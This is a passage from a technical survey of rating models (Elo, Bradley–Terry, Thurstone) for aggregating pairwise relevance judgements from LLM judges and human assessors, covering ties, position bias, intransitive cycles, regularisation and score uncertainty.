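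In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the order of comparisons affects Elo rankings. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and replayed the same results in different random orders. The order made little difference to the ranking when the better model won at least 60% of the time, but when the win rate was close to 50%, a single order could put the wrong model ahead, especially with a high $K$. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders made them stable. The results were similar with real human votes. Two Flan models with a 64–36 split kept their ranking, while two Dolly models with a 51–49 split needed averaging and a fairly small $K$ for a stable ranking.

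A very small $K$ causes a different problem. In one simulation, model A beat B 51% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and A never met C. With $K=1$, B's rating averaged 20 points above A's over 100 orderings of the comparisons. With $K=16$, A's averaged 7 points above B's, the gap a 51% win rate implies. The ranking at $K=1$ was probably wrong because the ratings were still far from their final values when the comparisons ran out.

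Averaging over 100 orders was reasonable advice for people committed to Elo, but fitting Bradley–Terry to all the results removes both the dependence on order and the need to choose $K$. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 4,321 human votes about 20 chatbots, averaging Elo over 1,000 random orders. The methods predicted the votes almost equally well (an AUC of 0.749 for Elo and 0.750 for Bradley–Terry, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they ranked some similar chatbots differently. For example, Koala-13B ranked above Vicuna-7B under Elo but below it under Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Elo giving Koala too much credit for its many wins over weak models.

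Sequential Elo is still in use. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges and Elo ratings to rank 16 language models, then added a Bradley–Terry fit because Elo depends on match order. Sequential updates are useful when results arrive one at a time and the next match depends on the current ratings, but they have no advantage for final document scores. Readers who prefer the familiar Elo scale can fit Bradley–Terry, multiply the scores by 174 and add 1000.

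### The Thurstone model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his model in 1927. It assumes that a judge's impression of a document varies around a fixed value. The impression of document $i$ is $x_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is normally distributed noise, and the judge picks the document with the higher impression. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is then

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\sigma_{ij}}}\right)$$

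where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the noise for document $i$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between the noise for the two documents. The simplest version gives all documents equal and independent noise and sets the denominator to 1. If the difference between the two impressions has a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, the result is Bradley–Terry.

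The two curves are nearly the same in the middle but not at the extremes. For each model, the table gives the score gap that corresponds to a given win rate, as a multiple of that model's gap for a 75% win rate.

| Win rate | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 |

If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Thurstone predicts that A will beat C 91% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 90%. A hundred comparisons per pair would be too few to tell these predictions apart. The choice of model matters more when one document almost always beats another, because Bradley–Terry then puts their scores further apart.

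*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts usually prefer the logistic curve because it is easier to compute and its heavier tails fit real data better. Pipitone and colleagues instead used the Thurstone model to make training scores for their reranker.

The full Thurstone model also estimates the variances and covariances. Ameli and colleagues included them in a study of 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, and this changed the rankings more than their treatment of ties did. Few document collections could support so many estimates. With 100 documents, there are 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate but only 4,950 pairs to compare. Ameli and colleagues used a simplified structure to reduce the number of estimates, even though they had an average of about 400 votes per pair.

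### Ties and the order of the documents in the prompt

Both Elo and Bradley–Terry can count a tie as half a win for each document. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, point out that this breaks the Bradley–Terry assumption that every comparison has a winner. They say it can still work well for estimating strengths rather than probabilities.

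Two older extensions treat a tie as a third possible result. In the Rao–Kupper model (1967), a judge declares a tie when the difference between the two documents is too small to notice, and the model estimates that threshold. In the Davidson model (1970), the probability of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{\nu+e^{(s_i-s_j)/2}+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/2}}$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Both models make ties most likely between equally good documents.

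The way ties are handled can change the scores a great deal. Suppose A beats B 40 times, loses 10 times and ties 50 times. Counting ties as half-wins puts A ahead by 108 Elo points, the Rao–Kupper model by 156 and the Davidson model by 241. In the Davidson model, the gap between the two documents depends only on the 40 wins and 10 losses. Counting ties as half-wins treats each one as evidence that the documents are close.

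The order of the documents depends less on how ties are handled. If every pair is compared the same number of times, counting ties as half-wins always gives the same ranking as the Davidson model, because both methods choose scores that make each document's expected points equal its actual points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Ameli and colleagues found that both older models misjudged the frequency of ties by more than 10% on chatbot votes. Their version, which lets the tendency to tie vary between pairs, cut the error about 100-fold. But it needs far more data than most queries will have, so counting a tie as half a win for each document is a sensible default.

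Some ties only reflect a verdict that changed when the two documents swapped places. Bradley–Terry can use both verdicts directly, with a term for the advantage of coming first. Butler and Whelan describe this as the equivalent of home advantage in sport:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j\mid i\text{ comes first})=\frac{\gamma\pi_i}{\gamma\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

With $\gamma=1.5$, the first of two equally good documents wins 60% of the time. A document that would otherwise win 95% of the time wins 96.6% when it comes first. The effect is largest for close pairs, which agrees with what Shi and colleagues found for LLM judges. The fit estimates $\gamma$ separately for each judge and dataset, but assumes that every document gains the same advantage from coming first. Including $\gamma$ is most useful when the document order in the prompts was not balanced, for example when the search engine's top result always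 came first.

### Soft preferences

If a judge returns a probability, a program can use that preference $p$ in place of the 1 or 0 for each comparison. The Elo update then uses $S_A=p$, and each comparison contributes the following to the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood:

$$p\log P(A\text{ beats }B)+(1-p)\log P(B\text{ beats }A)$$

If two documents were compared only with each other, a preference of 0.55 would put their scores 0.2 logits apart, and a preference of 0.95 would put them 2.9 logits apart. Recording only the winner would erase this difference.

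*Sparse Pairwise Re-ranking with Pre-trained Transformers* (Gienapp, Fröbe and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to aggregate comparisons from duoT5, an earlier pairwise ranking model. For each query, duoT5 compared every pair of the top 50 documents in both orders, for a total of 2,450 comparisons. On passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC deep learning tracks, adding up each document's probabilities gave an nDCG@10 of 0.691, as did a Bradley–Terry fit that used only the winners. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so rounding them lost little information.

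Bradley–Terry did worse than adding up probabilities on ClueWeb12, a collection of web pages. Gienapp and colleagues suspect this was because the fit ignored the size of the preferences, but they didn't test a Bradley–Terry fit with soft preferences, which would have settled the question.

The value of soft preferences depends on how well calibrated the judge's probabilities are. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B was nearly as confident when wrong as when right, with average probabilities equivalent to 2.9 and 3.6 logits respectively. An incorrect preference from this model would therefore shift the scores almost as much as a correct one.

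### Undefeated documents and infinite scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives an infinite score to a document that wins every comparison, because raising its score always makes the observed results a little more likely. Likewise, a document that loses every comparison gets a score of minus infinity.

Lester Ford published the general rule in 1957. A finite fit exists only if the documents cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. Equivalently, arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison must lead from every document to every other, directly or through other documents. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this as a necessary and sufficient condition for a single best fit.

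*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that the comparisons must link all the documents together and the results must go both ways. If the documents fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, further judging within the groups cannot rank one group against another.

Relevance judgements often break Ford's rule. The rule fails if one document is so clearly the best that it wins every comparison, or if the relevant documents win every comparison with the irrelevant ones. Newman removed 3 of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance fights so that the model would fit, but an evaluator can't drop the best document for a query.

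Infinite scores are easy to miss because a fitting program that stops at its limit on the number of steps can still print finite scores, which depend on where it stopped. Butler and Whelan say that infinite scores are the usual reason a program reaches this limit.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a mild assumption that no score is extreme. Newman's version gives each document one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average document, so a finite fit always exists. Another version assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes software that offers this option. Soft preferences also keep the scores finite if the comparisons link all the documents, because a preference of 0.99 counts as 0.01 of a win for the other document.

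Regularisation largely determines an undefeated document's score. Suppose a document wins all 20 of its comparisons against opponents whose scores stay fixed at the average.

| Method | Lead over the average, in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no regularisation | infinite |
| Bradley–Terry, a tenth of an imaginary win and loss | 921 |
| Bradley–Terry, one imaginary win and loss | 529 |
| Elo updates, $K=32$ | 218 |
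| Elo updates, $K=16$ | 130 |

Every row uses the same 20 results. Elo always gives a finite rating, but only because the document starts at the average and each win moves it a limited distance.

If a judge is perfectly consistent, preferring A to B, B to C and A to C every time, then every document beats all those below it. Butler and Whelan show that the unregularised model then gives each observed result a probability of 1, and that only the order of the documents is meaningful. Regularisation makes the scores finite, but its strength determines the gaps between them. With one comparison per pair, the gap between A and B is 158 Elo points if each document has one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, 430 points with a tenth of each, and 803 with a hundredth.

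### What a gap between scores means

A gap of 191 Elo points means that the judge would pick the higher-rated document about 75% of the time. The gap measures how consistently the judge prefers one document to the other, which can be very different from how much more relevant that document is.

Suppose a judge compares three documents for each of two queries. For the first query, document A gives the exact answer, B gives the same answer less clearly, and C gives it in passing. For the second, A gives the exact answer and B and C are both irrelevant, though B mentions the topic. A consistent judge orders each set A, B, C. The wins and losses are the same for both queries, so the scores are too. A human assessor might grade the first set 3, 3, 2 and the second 3, 0, 0.

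Inconsistent verdicts carry some information about how far apart two documents are. If a judge picks A over B only 60% of the time, the two are probably close on whatever the judge is comparing. A more reliable judge produces fewer of these disagreements, so the order can improve while the gaps between scores become harder to interpret.

The size of a gap also depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues gave each human annotator $k$ a discrimination value $\theta_k$, so that the probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ becomes

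$$P_k(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Doubling every score and halving every $\theta_k$ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't show whether the documents' scores are far apart or the annotators are good at distinguishing the documents. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets every $\theta_k$ to 1, and the gap between scores therefore depends on the judge. On the Elo scale, the same two documents are 191 points apart if the judge picks A over B 75% of the time, and 382 points apart if it does so 90% of the time.

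The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Programs therefore fix the average at zero, or at 1000 for Elo. A query with 100 irrelevant candidates then has the same average score as a query with 100 good ones, and the least bad of the irrelevant documents can have a high rating. Regularisation ties the scores to an imaginary average document, but they still aren't absolute, because the average depends on that query's own candidates.

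The order of the scores is much more trustworthy than their spacing. Before treating a gap between scores as a difference in relevance, an evaluator should refit the model with weaker and stronger regularisation to check that the gap reflects the judge's verdicts. A gap that changes a lot comes mainly from the regularisation. Even if the gap holds steady, only human grades can show how much relevance it represents.

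### When counting wins is enough

If every pair has been compared the same number of times, counting wins gives the same order as Bradley–Terry. With one comparison per pair and fitted scores $s_k$, the wins $W_i$ of document $i$ satisfy

$$W_i+\tfrac12=\sum_k\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_k)}}$$

where the sum includes the document itself, which contributes the ½. The right-hand side is the same function for every document, and it rises with $s_i$. More wins therefore always mean a higher score. The same argument holds with Newman's regularisation, since every document gets the same imaginary comparisons.

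Win counts need no fitting and can handle undefeated documents. They are also well studied, and *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses how well they recover the true order. Arabzadeh and Clarke used win counts to score documents.

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested Elo, Bradley–Terry, a Markov chain method, and Glicko, a version of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. They used two sets of human votes about language models. The first, SLAM, had 11 models with 501 to 529 matches each. The second, from the website Chatbot Arena, had 57 models with 954 to 30,416 matches each.

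On the balanced SLAM data, the plain win rate had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Elo and 0.98 or 0.99 with the other three methods. All four predicted unseen results about equally well. On the uneven Arena data, the correlations with the win rate ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, so the choice of method mattered more.

Bradley–Terry was best on both datasets at keeping three models in the order implied by their head-to-head results. But its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for predicting unseen Arena results was 0.82, below Elo's 0.90 and Glicko's 0.88. Daynauth and colleagues attribute its lower score to the uneven number of matches. That may be part of the reason, but Elo and Bradley–Terry predict results with the same formula, and Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between them on other Arena votes. Implementation details could explain a gap this large.

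Daynauth and colleagues recommend against using Elo at all, partly because two runs with 10,000 random orders each ranked the same two models in opposite order. Ratings moved by more than 10 points between the runs. Random order can hardly explain this if the runs averaged the ratings. Boubdir and colleagues reported a standard error of about 3 points for 100 orders at $K=16$, which implies about 0.3 points for 10,000. Daynauth and colleagues used $K=25$, which would raise that only slightly. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether averaging works, though Bradley–Terry makes averaging unnecessary anyway.

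Their recommendation of Glicko for large, uneven datasets is less relevant to documents, because an evaluator can usually give every document the same number of comparisons. It is harder to give every document equally strong opponents. Random pairing does this roughly, so win counts remain a fair approximation if each document has enough comparisons.

Win counts can mislead after a Swiss tournament, because the better documents face stronger opponents. Suppose one document wins 5 of 10 comparisons against opponents rated 200 points above average, and another wins 5 of 10 against opponents rated 200 points below average. Both have five wins, but Bradley–Terry rates the first about 400 points higher.

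## Whether the judgements fit on one scale

The Elo, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone methods all assume that one number per document can explain every comparison. This assumption fails if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no three numbers can reproduce those preferences. A fitting program still returns scores for these documents, so an evaluator has to check for such conflicts separately.

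### Weak and strong transitivity

Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. LLM verdicts vary, so statisticians state this condition in probabilities. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the judge picks A over B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least ½.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires $p_{AC}\ge\tfrac12$. The documents then have an order in which each one wins at least half its comparisons with any document below it.
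- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires $p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},p_{BC})$. A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

Bradley–Terry is stricter than either, because the win rates for A over B and B over C determine the win rate for A over C exactly. In the table, the judge picks A over B and B over C each 75% of the time. Each row gives a possible win rate for A over C and the predictions of a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs.

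| A beats C, observed | Transitivity | A beats B and B beats C, predicted | A beats C, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | strong, exact fit | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | strong | 70% | 85% |
| 60% | weak only | 62% | 73% |
| 40% | neither | 55% | 60% |

In the last row the judge prefers C to A, and the model predicts the opposite.

The worst case is a balanced cycle, in which the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90% of the time. Every document wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. The rating model then predicts 50% for every pair, although the judge has a clear preference in each. More comparisons would make the score estimates more precise but leave them equal.

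### Why the choice of pairs then matters

If one number per document explains the win rates, an evaluator can skip many pairs and still expect the same scores, as long as the comparisons link all the documents. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved that whenever the log-odds of winning don't add up across pairs, at least two schedules of comparisons lead to different long-run Elo ratings. The same is true of Bradley–Terry scores, which Elo approximates.

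The proof uses schedules with only one path of comparisons between any two documents. The model can then match every compared pair exactly, and the gap between two documents is the sum of the gaps along the path. A schedule that connects them by a different path gives a different sum unless the gaps happen to be additive.

This can change the order of the documents even without a cycle. For example, a judge might pick A over B 60% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time.

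| Pairs compared | Order | Gap between A and B, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A leads by 70 |
| A–C and B–C | B, A, C | B leads by 311 |
| All three, equally often | B, A, C | B leads by 25 |

Document A beats each of the other two documents more than half the time, but it comes second under two of the three schedules. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) also warn in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo can produce inconsistent orders under arbitrary matchmaking, even when the underlying preferences are transitive. Scores from a Swiss tournament may therefore differ from all-pairs scores no matter how many times the judge repeats each comparison.

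### Counting cycles

Three forced choices among A, B and C have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles. A judge that tossed a coin would therefore produce cycles in 25% of triples. If the judge has compared every pair once, the number of cycles $T$ follows from the win totals alone. With $n$ documents and $w_i$ wins for document $i$,

$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\binom{w_i}{2}$$

Every triple of documents without a cycle has exactly one document that beats the other two. A document with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so adding this up over all documents gives the number of triples without a cycle. For example, four documents with 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins form four triples, and the sum is 3, so one triple is a cycle.

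*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) extends this check to incomplete data. If the evaluator picks pairs at random, the share of cycles among the fully compared triples is an unbiased estimate of the overall share. For 150 documents, 1,500 random pairs would include about 1,300 such triples. A Swiss tournament favours pairs of documents with similar scores, so the share of cycles among its triples would probably be higher than the overall share.

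Some cycles occur even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. In the first row of the first table, single verdicts on the three pairs form a cycle 11% of the time because the judge sometimes picks the weaker document. A fair baseline is the share of cycles in verdicts simulated from the fitted scores. If the share in the real verdicts is well above that baseline, this is evidence that the model doesn't fit.

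Pokharel and colleagues test instead whether the share of cycles falls as the number of items grows, as it does in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores. The share stayed flat for three small LLM judges that compared people in need of housing or emergency care. This is not evidence against Bradley–Terry, because the study varied the number of items by drawing random subsets of the same people, and for any judge the expected share of cycles is the same whatever the size of the subset.

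A low share of cycles isn't evidence of accuracy either. A judge that always picked the longer document would never produce a cycle.

### Predicting held-out pairs

A more direct check is to leave out some pairs, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the judge's verdicts on the pairs left out. When the model gives one document a 75% chance of winning, that document should win about 75% of the time. The evaluator has to leave out every comparison of a pair, including the one in the swapped order, or the model will have been fitted to verdicts on the same pairs it is meant to predict. Predictions near 50% on pairs where the judge always picks the same document are a sign that the judgements may not fit on one scale, because a balanced cycle produces such predictions.

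Tang and colleagues ran a formal test of this kind on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and human votes on chatbots. For most of them, they fitted scores to one part of the data and checked whether adding those scores as inputs improved a new fit to the other part. The added scores should make no difference if Bradley–Terry is correct, but the test rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight.

Even so, Elo or a closely related method predicted results best on seven of the eight. On tennis, Elo had an average log loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.624, compared with 0.682 for a model that used each pair's own past win rate. Giving each player a 50% chance of winning gives 0.693. A more flexible model predicted better only on the card game Hearthstone, where each of the 27 competitors had about 4,600 games.

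With a large dataset, a statistical test can reject a model over small errors, so the size of the errors matters more than the rejection. In amount of data, a document with 20 comparisons is much closer to a tennis player with about 50 matches than to a Hearthstone competitor. For most document collections, a model that gives each document a single score will probably predict better than a more complex one, even if the single-score model is not quite right.

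### How consistent people are

Human judgements contain cycles too. Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, had crowd workers compare 12 documents for each of 12 queries, with at least three workers per pair, and combined the answers by majority vote. With forced choices, 96% of triples were transitive. They cite an earlier study that found 99% for trained assessors.

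When workers could also call two documents equivalent, only 75% of triples were transitive. Most violations were in triples with two or more ties, only 32% of which were transitive. If A ties with B and B ties with C, A can still be better than C, because two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. The Rao–Kupper model predicts this pattern even though it places all documents on one scale. Counts of violations that include ties therefore overstate how badly one scale fits.

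### How consistent LLM judges are

Ties also account for most of the violations in Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared chatbots' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, judging each pair twice in each order. The team averaged the probabilities and counted averages from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties.

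For four sets of three chatbots, Xu and colleagues counted the instructions on which a judge's three preferences conflicted. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0% to 8.5%, and it was highest when all three chatbots were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23%. Without the tie rule, neither judge exceeded 2.9%. That low figure doesn't make GPT-3.5-Turbo a good judge, because swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on over 96% of instructions.

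Position bias was closely linked to the conflicts. For the three similar chatbots, all of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences stayed the same after the swap on 217 instructions, and only one of these instructions had a conflict. Of the other 588 instructions, 67 had a conflict. Position bias may not have caused all 67, because close pairs probably cause both flips and conflicts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is also intransitive in itself, but only one instruction supports that for these three chatbots and the standard prompt.

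Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict raised the number of conflicts from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the tie rule, although its preferences became more stable when the order of each pair was swapped. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that reasoning produced more intransitive verdicts but higher accuracy. Choosing a prompt only because it produces fewer cycles could therefore make the judge worse.

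*LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of the top 100 search passages for each of the 43 queries from the 2019 TREC track. It presented each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as ties. Among the 161,700 triples per query, GPT-4 produced about 79 cycles, and 4,528 violations when ties counted. In 82% of those violations, two pairs were tied and the third was not, which can happen on a single scale. Gemma-7B averaged less than one cycle per query but 13,483 violations, because its strong position bias turned many of its preferences into ties. An evaluator should therefore report the number of ties as well as cycles.

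In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and three open models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles on four criteria. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one. In their view, the average hides this inconsistency.

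Most of that contrast comes from the number of triples per article. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so if 2% of triples were cycles at random, 68% of articles would have at least one. For Mistral Small, which had the highest share of cycles, the same calculation gives 90%, but only 50% of its articles had one. Its cycles were concentrated in fewer articles than chance would predict, partly because one odd verdict can create several cycles. On one article, 30% of its triples were cycles, more than coin tosses would produce on average. The share of triples that are cycles is therefore worth checking for each query, as Gupta and Kumar recommend. Checking only whether a query has any cycle isn't useful, because a query with 100 documents almost certainly has one.

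| Study | Judge | Cycles without ties | Violations including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and Berberich | Crowd workers | 4% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.3–2.9% | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.3–2.0% | 20.9–22.9% |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.05% | 2.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Gemma-7B | under 0.001% | 8.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four LLMs | 0.8–4.1% | no ties allowed |

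The studies used different material, and Zeng and colleagues turned unstable verdicts into ties before counting cycles, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, these LLM judges produced cycles about as rarely as people did. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates on long answers, from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

### What a tournament can average out

A few conflicting judgements may do little harm when an evaluator rates chatbots. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 chatbots over all the instructions, they found no cycles. Rankings based on win rate against one fixed opponent were less reliable, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever opponent they faced.

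Comparing all the pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, with a correction for answer length, raised Kendall's τ with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86. That put about 4 more of the 190 pairs in the right order.

The SWIM tournament uses fewer comparisons and worked almost as well as comparing all the pairs. A new chatbot first meets a random opponent, and the program refits the Bradley–Terry scores. The chatbot then meets the closest-scoring opponent it has not yet faced, and this step repeats. When 20 chatbots are already ranked, a new one needs only five opponents.

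Each match in SWIM averages the verdicts on 805 instructions, so conflicting verdicts can cancel out. This can't happen when a document is scored for a single query.

### Telling noise from a stable conflict

An evaluator can look for the cause of a cycle by judging its three pairs again, several times and in both orders. If random variation or position bias caused the cycle, it will often disappear, or the win rates will move towards 50%. Such cycles are fairly harmless because the documents are close and should get similar scores.

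In *BlitzRank*, Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026) treat documents in a cycle as tied. They had GPT-4.1 order passages from the 2019 track in groups of ten and combined the results. The BM25 scores of passages in the same cycle had about 40% less spread than those of neighbouring passages, which suggests that passages in a cycle were similar, at least in wording.

Other cycles are stable because the documents are relevant in different respects. For example, three documents about treating back pain might rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for directness, B, C, A for detail and C, A, B for recency. A judge that picks whichever document is better in two of the three respects will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports such cycles among language models when accuracy, speed and other benchmark measures each count as one vote. Those measures are fixed numbers,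 so a noisy judge can't be the cause.

The other document in a pair can also affect the model's judgement. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp looks relevant beside one explaining that otters control urchins, but a model may reject it without that context. In the paper's test, a small model read two documents at a time and marked the relevant ones. About 9% of the variation in its judgements came from changing the other document, 16% from the order of the documents, and the rest from the model's randomness.

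In a stable cycle, unlike a noisy one, the judge has a clear preference in all three pairs. A judge with no preference between two documents has only about a 1% chance of picking a given one in at least nine of ten calls, so three preferences this strong are unlikely to be noise. The wording of the prompt should vary between calls, because a model can repeat the same mistake when it sees the same prompt.

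No rating method can correctly rank the items in a stable cycle, because the judge's preferences don't imply a correct ranking. The evaluator can say in the prompt which kind of relevance matters most, or collect a separate score for each kind. Xu and colleagues tried a milder version, giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of yes/no questions for each instruction, and conflicts fell only from 68 to 64. But almost all of those conflicts involved preferences that changed with the order in which the answers were shown, so this was a poor test of whether clearer criteria can resolve stable cycles.

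## How many comparisons a stable score needs

Papers use "convergence" to mean that scores stop moving, that they match the scores the judge would produce by comparing every pair, or that they match human judgement. Enough comparisons will make the scores stop moving, but they can't make the judge agree with people. If the judge's preferences don't fit on one scale, matching its all-pairs scores requires comparing new pairs, not repeating old ones.

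Han and Kim tested how many verdicts it takes to reach the human answer, using 23 pairs of chatbots on which users had a fairly clear preference. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts for each pair. A sample size was enough if at least 95% of the samples favoured the chatbot that users preferred overall. For the judges Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, while the users' own votes needed 50 or more on 8 pairs. But no sample size was enough for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 6 pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 on 8 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge either had almost no preference or preferred the other chatbot, in which case more verdicts would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

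*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found a similar limit in how well one judge's scores generalise to other judges. Reliability levelled off as the number of test items grew, and on three of four benchmarks, adding a second judge at 30 items improved it more than any number of extra items could. The limit depended on which judges were in the set. In a set of nine judges, a single judge's scores could not reach the conventional standard of reliability on any of the four benchmarks, but they could on three when the set contained only the six current-generation models.

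### The error in one score

The uncertainty of a Bradley–Terry score depends mainly on the number of comparisons and how close they were. If the model gives a document a probability $p$ of winning a comparison, the result has a variance of $p(1-p)$. This is also the amount of information that the comparison provides about the document's score. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, proved that the error in a score is approximately the document's surplus of wins over the expected number, divided by the total information:

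$$\hat s_i-s_i\approx\frac{\sum_k (y_k-p_k)}{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the document won comparison $k$ and 0 if it lost. The variance of the numerator equals the denominator, so the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

Against equally good opponents, the win probability $p$ is ½, so each comparison contributes ¼ to the Fisher information. After $m$ comparisons, the standard error of the score is $2/\sqrt m$ logits, or $347/\sqrt m$ Elo points.

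For example, a document with 20 such comparisons should win 10, with a standard deviation of 2.24 wins. Each extra win raises its score by about 35 Elo points, so the score's standard error is 78 points. With only 8 comparisons, each extra win raises the score by 87 points and the standard error is 123 points.

The error in the gap between two documents' scores is larger than the error in a single score, because both scores are uncertain. The table gives the 95% margin of error for a gap and the chance that the fit puts two documents in the wrong order when their true scores are 100 Elo points apart.

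| Comparisons per document | Standard error of one score | 95% margin for a gap | Chance of the wrong order at 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 123 | ±340 | 28% |
| 20 | 78 | ±215 | 18% |
| 50 | 49 | ±136 | 8% |
| 99 | 35 | ±97 | 2% |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The 20 comparisons per document in SABER-Math are therefore enough to separate good documents from poor ones, but not to reliably rank documents with similar scores.

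These figures treat the opponents' scores as known. In a large random schedule, uncertainty in those scores adds about 8% to the standard error at 8 comparisons and 3% at 20. The formula fails for undefeated documents, whose scores depend on the regularisation. If the judge returns well-calibrated probabilities instead of wins and losses, the error can be smaller.

### Why close pairs provide the most information

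The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two documents are equally likely to win. If the judge is almost certain to prefer one document, the verdict adds very little to what the scores already imply.

| Chance that the better document wins | Gap in Elo points | Information | Comparisons needed to equal one even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 75% | 191 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 382 | 0.09 | 2.8 |
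| 99% | 798 | 0.01 | 25 |

Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, derived a rule that chooses the next pair by multiplying $p(1-p)$ by the current uncertainty about the gap between the two scores. A close pair is therefore worth judging only while that gap is still uncertain.

### Linking the documents

The comparison graph must be connected, meaning that the comparisons link every document to every other, directly or through other documents. Otherwise the gap in scores between unlinked groups comes from the regularisation alone.

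If an evaluator picks pairs completely at random, the graph is likely to be connected only when the average number of comparisons per document exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of documents, which is 4.6 for 100 documents. Even with an average of 8, about 2% of queries would contain a document that the judge never saw. Scheduling the comparisons in rounds avoids this, because each document is compared with a different document in every round. If the pairings within rounds are random, three rounds nearly always connect all the documents.

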